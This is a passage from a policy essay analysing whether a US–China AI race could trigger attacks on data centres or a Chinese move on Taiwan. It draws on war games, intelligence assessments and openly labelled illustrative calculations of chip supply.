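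Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that one country would race to superintelligence alone if the threat of sabotage disappeared, but Mazarr and his colleagues fear that someone will act on a false alarm while the threat remains.

If hardening will make American data centres safe from attack in three years, a follower that is seriously considering attacking them has a reason to do so before then. Hardening is less likely to provoke an attack if the leader does it early, while the follower still has little reason to strike.

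### What war games can show

RAND has also asked people what they would do. Girven reports that RAND researchers ran 52 two-hour exercises in a year, using nine imaginary crises. Participants played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at about 13 players per exercise.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a simulated crisis called Two Moonshots, with about 80 players in total if the runs were of average size. In a meeting led by someone playing the US national security adviser, participants discussed the crisis and recommended what the president should do. They first received intelligence that China's Communist Party would spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have passed the threshold for AGI and wanted government support.

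Players who thought the advantage of being first would be large favoured a more aggressive response and were prepared to bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to check companies' claims about AGI for itself.

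These results fit the view that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous, but they are weak evidence about war. The players were advising an American president about a fictional China, so the exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American lead. The players also didn't risk losing a city, and they had to accept that AGI might be months away, which real officials might refuse to believe.

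Six runs are too few to estimate how often a government would attack. Even if none of the six groups had recommended using force, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39 per cent. Researchers can't simply pool the 52 exercises either, because they covered nine different crises. To test whether near parity matters, they would need to include Chinese players and run the same crisis many times, changing only the size of the AI gap. Some groups would be told that China was three months behind and others that it was two years behind.

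The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) has recommended that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China's development of advanced AI. Such an exercise could show officials that they lack good options or disagree about what would justify an attack. It could also alarm Beijing if word got out, since China could not easily tell whether the US was planning an attack or only preparing for the possibility.

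## Would China time a move on Taiwan by its position in AI?

The public evidence, most of it American, suggests that Beijing, in considering an attack on Taiwan, pays less attention to its position in AI than to the state of its own forces, Taiwanese politics and whether the United States would intervene. If a government were going to time an attack by its position in AI, the signs should be easiest to find here, because Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China and its factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Beijing claims the island, which governs itself, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States arms Taiwan and might fight for it.

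### Where the 2027 date came from

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that he expected the threat to Taiwan to become real within six years. Xataka's *En 2021, un almirante lanzó una predicción sobre China que hizo temblar* ("In 2021, an admiral made a prediction about China that caused tremors") reports that analysts then began to speak of a "Davidson window". It also reports that in 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said China's leader, Xi Jinping, had ordered China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. Beijing has never publicly confirmed the order.

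An order to be ready isn't a decision to attack. General Ronald Clark was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and now commands the US Army in the Pacific. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that his command still treated 2027 as a deadline for its own preparations, not as a forecast of war. The date also predates the current AI race. Davidson gave his warning 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he can hardly have based it on the gap in frontier models.

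American intelligence agencies moved further from the 2027 date in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, judging that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan that year and had no fixed timeline for unification (Focus Taiwan, *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). They expected Beijing to weigh factors such as the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention before using force. AI is not among the examples they gave, though it could affect both the PLA's readiness and how damaging a war with the United States would be for China. They also found that Chinese officials see "a high risk of failure" in an amphibious invasion (quoted in Liang, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

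Reuters reported in October 2026 that American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its sources, all anonymous, gave two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed the PLA's preparations and left the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces with only two active members, including Xi himself. Beijing also wanted to see who won Taiwan's 2028 election. Some Chinese officials hoped for a friendlier government, but one official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won a fourth term.

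On 28 November 2026 the DPP won ten of Taiwan's 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. In *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, Ha (2026) thinks this improves the party's chances of winning the national election. The political event that American officials associate most closely with a Chinese attack has therefore become more likely for reasons unconnected with AI.

Other American bodies are more concerned about 2027. The Pentagon's report of December 2025 said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 and was refining options to take the island by "brute force", according to the Taipei Times (2026). *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) notes that the same report called the build-up "historic". The Pentagon had apparently not published its next edition by early December 2026. In November, a commission that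 advises Congress found steady progress towards the 2027 goal despite the purges, according to *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* (Gertz). The commission also found that the purges had given Xi more control over decisions about war than any Chinese leader since Mao. That could make an attack harder for outsiders to predict, because fewer people could talk him out of one.

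American confidence about 2027 could also be wrong in the way Israel's was in 1973, if China chose a smaller operation than the one American analysts have in mind. The Prospect Foundation (2026), a Taiwanese research institute, points out that the public analysis in the March assessment covers only an invasion. A naval blockade, a campaign of missile strikes, or attacks on power and communications would take less military skill, and the PLA may already be able to carry them out.

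### The argument for acting early

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI could bring an attack forward. For years, many analysts thought Taiwan's chip factories acted as a "silicon shield", because a war would cut China off from chips it needed. American export controls have since cut off much of that supply, so China has less to lose if the factories stop. The United States has more to lose, since companies such as Nvidia design the best AI chips but rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them.

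If Beijing concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough in AI and that China couldn't catch up by its own efforts, an attack on Taiwan might serve both to unify the island with China and to cut off America's supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China would have reason to hurry, because TSMC is building plants in Arizona, and the more those plants can make, the less it would hurt the United States to lose the ones in Taiwan. They doubt that the United States will become much less dependent on Taiwan before 2030, so in their account China has until some time after that to act.

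This early strike would make sense only if Chinese leaders believed the United States was taking a permanent lead in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't claim Chinese leaders believe this. They call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near, and they note that China seems to put more effort into using AI in areas such as robotics than into reaching AGI first. They also say more than once that politics will matter most in any decision about Taiwan.

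Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They warn that China may feel compelled to race anyway if the story catches on. Similarly, American officials who describe AI as a contest with one winner could give Beijing a reason to see Taiwan's chip factories as a target, even if the description is inaccurate.

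### What losing the chip plants would do to each side

If TSMC stopped work, the United States would lose growth in computing capacity, and the loss would increase with every month that replacement chips failed to arrive. Existing data centres would still run the next day, and both China and the United States would keep the models and chips they already had.

Estimates of how long the chip industry would take to recover from losing TSMC vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two. In one, other chipmakers catch up with TSMC in 20 months. In the other, world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A drop that long would be a disaster for the whole world economy, and the gap in AI would be one of many concerns.

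The shorter estimate, 20 months, allows a rough calculation. Apart from that estimate and the 4 per cent below, the figures are invented. Suppose the United States has 100 units of AI computing power and China has 15. In peacetime the American stock doubles every ten months, so it would grow by 300 units in 20 months. China's own factories would add 12 units in that time. That is 4 per cent of the American growth, the same ratio that Anthropic cites for Huawei's output to Nvidia's in 2026. China would also get 30 units from foreign chips that it buys, smuggles or rents. In a war it would lose those 30 units, because the United States would surely stop selling it chips and crack down on smugglers.

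| What happens over 20 months | American stock | Chinese stock | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 400 | 57 | 7.0 times |
| War; no new American chips, Chinese factories keep working | 100 | 27 | 3.7 times |
| War; a quarter of the expected American chips, Chinese factories keep working | 175 | 27 | 6.5 times |
| War; a quarter of the expected American chips, Chinese factories stop | 175 | 15 | 11.7 times |

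China gains a lot only if the United States gets almost no new chips. If plants in Arizona and elsewhere supply even a quarter of what America expected, the American advantage in computing power hardly changes. If American forces or hackers also stop China's factories, the advantage grows. Even in its best case, China ends the period with about a quarter of America's computing power. If its output doubled every year and the United States still got no new chips, China would need about four years to catch up.

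It is uncertain whether America could count on a quarter. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain that in 2025 the Arizona plant still had to send chips back to Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, so it did not yet give America an independent supply. Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), counts 150 Taiwanese suppliers for Nvidia's newest system alone. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but Hsiao doubts that the Arizona plants will make much difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because the plants are short of workers and water.

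A government that feared American superintelligence might care less about the ratio than about how long the United States would be delayed. In the table, the United States without new chips would have 100 units of computing power instead of the 400 it had expected. If growth then resumed at the old pace, it would reach any later target about 20 months late, which is more than twice the current lag in AI models. But the United States could make up part of the delay, as it could after an attack on data centres, and China would have to survive the war that caused the delay.

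The benefit would come too late to help China win that war. An invasion would probably succeed or fail within weeks or months, and both militaries would fight with the AI they had at the start. If China attacked because it was falling behind in AI, it would be fighting with worse AI in order to narrow the gap a year or two later.

China is also unlikely to capture the factories in working order. According to the forum post, one side or the other would probably destroy many of them, and much of TSMC's skill depends on its engineers, who would be reluctant to work for an occupier. A blockade might leave the factories intact, but exports could then resume as soon as it ended.

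### Would Beijing fight over chips?

In reply to these arguments, Hsiao says that AI has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party wanted the island long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to getting it. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule to stop firms such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Hsiao argues that if Xi wanted Taiwan for its chip factories, China would not be cutting its AI industry off from them.

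That is good evidence against a plan to seize the factories, but it doesn't rule out a plan to deny them to the United States. China would lose less from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it no longer used TSMC, so the rule would make a denial attack less harmful to China, even if the regulators didn't intend this.

Both countries' efforts to make their own chips also affect China's timing. China has a reason to wait while its factories improve, because losing foreign supplies would then hurt it less. But losing Taiwan will also do less harm to American AI as American factories improve, which gives China a reason to hurry. Nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence which country's factories are improving faster. If Hsiao is right about the delays in Arizona, China has more time than Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest, and the pressure to act before 2030 is weaker.

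### The argument for waiting until near parity

A follower that waited for near parity would attack when American forces could no longer count on better AI. Hindustan Times' *Does the Iran war increase the risk of a Chinese attack*, an article on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026, comes closest to supporting this idea. It argues that Xi could still benefit from waiting, partly because even overstretched American forces could inflict huge losses on an invasion fleet, and it mentions their recent experience of using AI in battle. If the PLA could match that experience, it might lose fewer ships in an invasion. But the article doesn't suggest that Beijing is waiting for this. The advantage it describes is in using AI in the field, and a Chinese laboratory could match the best American model without giving the PLA any practice in war.

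AI would also have to matter a great deal to compete with politics in China's choice of date. To use invented figures, suppose China thinks an invasion has an 80 per cent chance of success if the United States stays out and 30 per cent if it fights, and that the United States is 60 per cent likely to fight. The overall chance of success is then 50 per cent. If near parity in fielded AI raised China's chance against the Americans from 30 to 40 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 56 per cent. If a political change in Washington instead halved the likelihood of American intervention, it would rise to 65 per cent. Beijing can't in fact be sure that the Americans would fight. President Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip", according to the Straits Times.

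The events of 2026 are a weak test of whether China would time a move this way. Chinese models came unusually close to American ones on some measures between July and early October. If Beijing timed its moves by frontier models, it should have been tempted to act then, yet American officials thought an invasion less likely than before. China did send more than 100 ships into the waters near Taiwan at the end of October, its largest naval deployment so far, and practised landings for several weeks, but large exercises around Taiwan had been common for years. The test is weak because closeness in models may have changed nothing in the PLA, and because American officials can't know Xi's plans.

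Direct evidence from China would be better, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite no Chinese official or military text that links the date of an attack to AI, though they have the most reason to. Such texts may exist, and a government planning a surprise would keep them secret. The Hindustan Times article reports that many Chinese military thinkers believe in a "strategic window of opportunity" to take Taiwan, and that many place it in the next few years. They expect it to close when the United States has reorganised its forces in Asia and Taiwan has improved its defences, so this window doesn't depend on AI.

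The public evidence is about how China might attack Taiwan, not when. Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului* ("China used AI to simulate the invasion of Taiwan"), relaying a story in *The Telegraph*, describes a simulation by the Chinese company BladeAI. The software proposes striking an early-warning radar station first, then Patriot missile batteries and two air bases, and estimates that the PLA could knock out much of Taiwan's defences in 48 hours. Until recently the company advertised that it had sold its target-finding module to a PLA academy. This shows that a Chinese firm sees a market for AI in planning a war over Taiwan, but it is not evidence that anyone in Beijing is waiting for better software before attacking.

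### How long could China afford to wait?

Waiting beyond near parity makes sense if the PLA is improving faster than its opponents, and by many measures it is. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reports a consultancy's estimate that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia’s power balance* reports that an Australian research institute puts the overall gap in power between the two countries in Asia at 5.3 points out of 100, down from 6.7 in 2025 and the smallest since its index began in 2018. By 2028 Xi should also have replaced the generals he removed.

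Analysts disagree about how close the PLA is to being able to take Taiwan. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, argues that China can't conquer Taiwan and won't be able to soon, mainly because it has too few landing ships. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, replies that Blair leaves out civilian ships. China has modified commercial ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive out of them into the sea, and has built floating bridges to unload cargo where there is no port. Shugart thinks China may already have a credible, though far from certain, path to success. If he is right, China has less to gain from waiting than Blair's account implies.

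The institute's researchers attribute the narrower gap more to American mistakes than to Chinese progress, and the cause affects how long the gap will stay narrow. The war with Iran has drawn American forces out of the Pacific and used up many of the weapons needed to defend Taiwan, including missile interceptors. Once the war ends, the United States can start to rebuild its stocks. A follower whose odds have risen because the leader is worn out should expect them to fall as the leader recovers, and in the stopping model such a follower attacks shortly before the peak. Ely Ratner, who ran Asia policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, said in the Hindustan Times article that a less ready American military brings forward the date when China could expect a quick victory. But he didn't think the war had made an attack much more likely in the near term.

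A long war in the Middle East could also give China a reason to wait. While the war continues, China need not hurry to exploit American weakness, and the PLA can practise landings and study how the Americans fight. The pressure to act would come at the end of the war, when American weapons stocks were at their lowest and about to recover. Taiwan's plans suggest a later limit. It means to raise defence spending from 3 to 5 per cent of national output by 2030 and to finish a new missile-defence system by 2033. Xi will be 79 in 2032, when his expected fourth term ends.

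Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that searching for a date is a mistake. He grew up in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and describes a building boom there that includes an international airport three kilometres from an island Taiwan controls. China also pays companies in Fujian to hire young Taiwanese. He takes the construction and the hiring scheme as signs that Beijing means to draw Taiwan in slowly and will use force only if Taipei formally declares independence. The hiring scheme supports his argument better than the airport does, since a government can build an airport while preparing for war.

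### A war before either government takes AGI seriously

Most forecasts of AI progress treat a war over Taiwan as a result of the AI race, if they mention one at all. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the war could easily come first. Several forecasters who once expected AI to take off around 2027 now expect it in the 2030s, while the reasons for a Chinese attack (Xi's age, a shrinking population and slower growth) will affect Beijing's decisions well before then. When the post appeared, a prediction market put the chance of an invasion at about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. The post's writer thought the 2027 figure was a little high, and American officials have since become more doubtful that China will invade by then.

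Such a war would still change the AI race, even though AI had no part in its timing. Chips would be scarce, so both countries would probably progress more slowly. If neither government yet cared much about AGI, each might also make decisions about AI that it later regretted. To end a blockade, for example, Washington might offer to relax its export controls or let China buy from TSMC again, and might see this as a minor concession that opened a market for American companies. China could then come out of the crisis much closer to the United States in AI without having aimed for that.

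Leaders might instead discover the importance of AI during a war, when the usual restraints on attacking a rival's laboratories and data centres would already be gone. Mueller's warning that either power might hit the other's AI sector in a war over Taiwan fits this case best, because a government that would never have started a war over AI could still add a few data centres to its existing target list.
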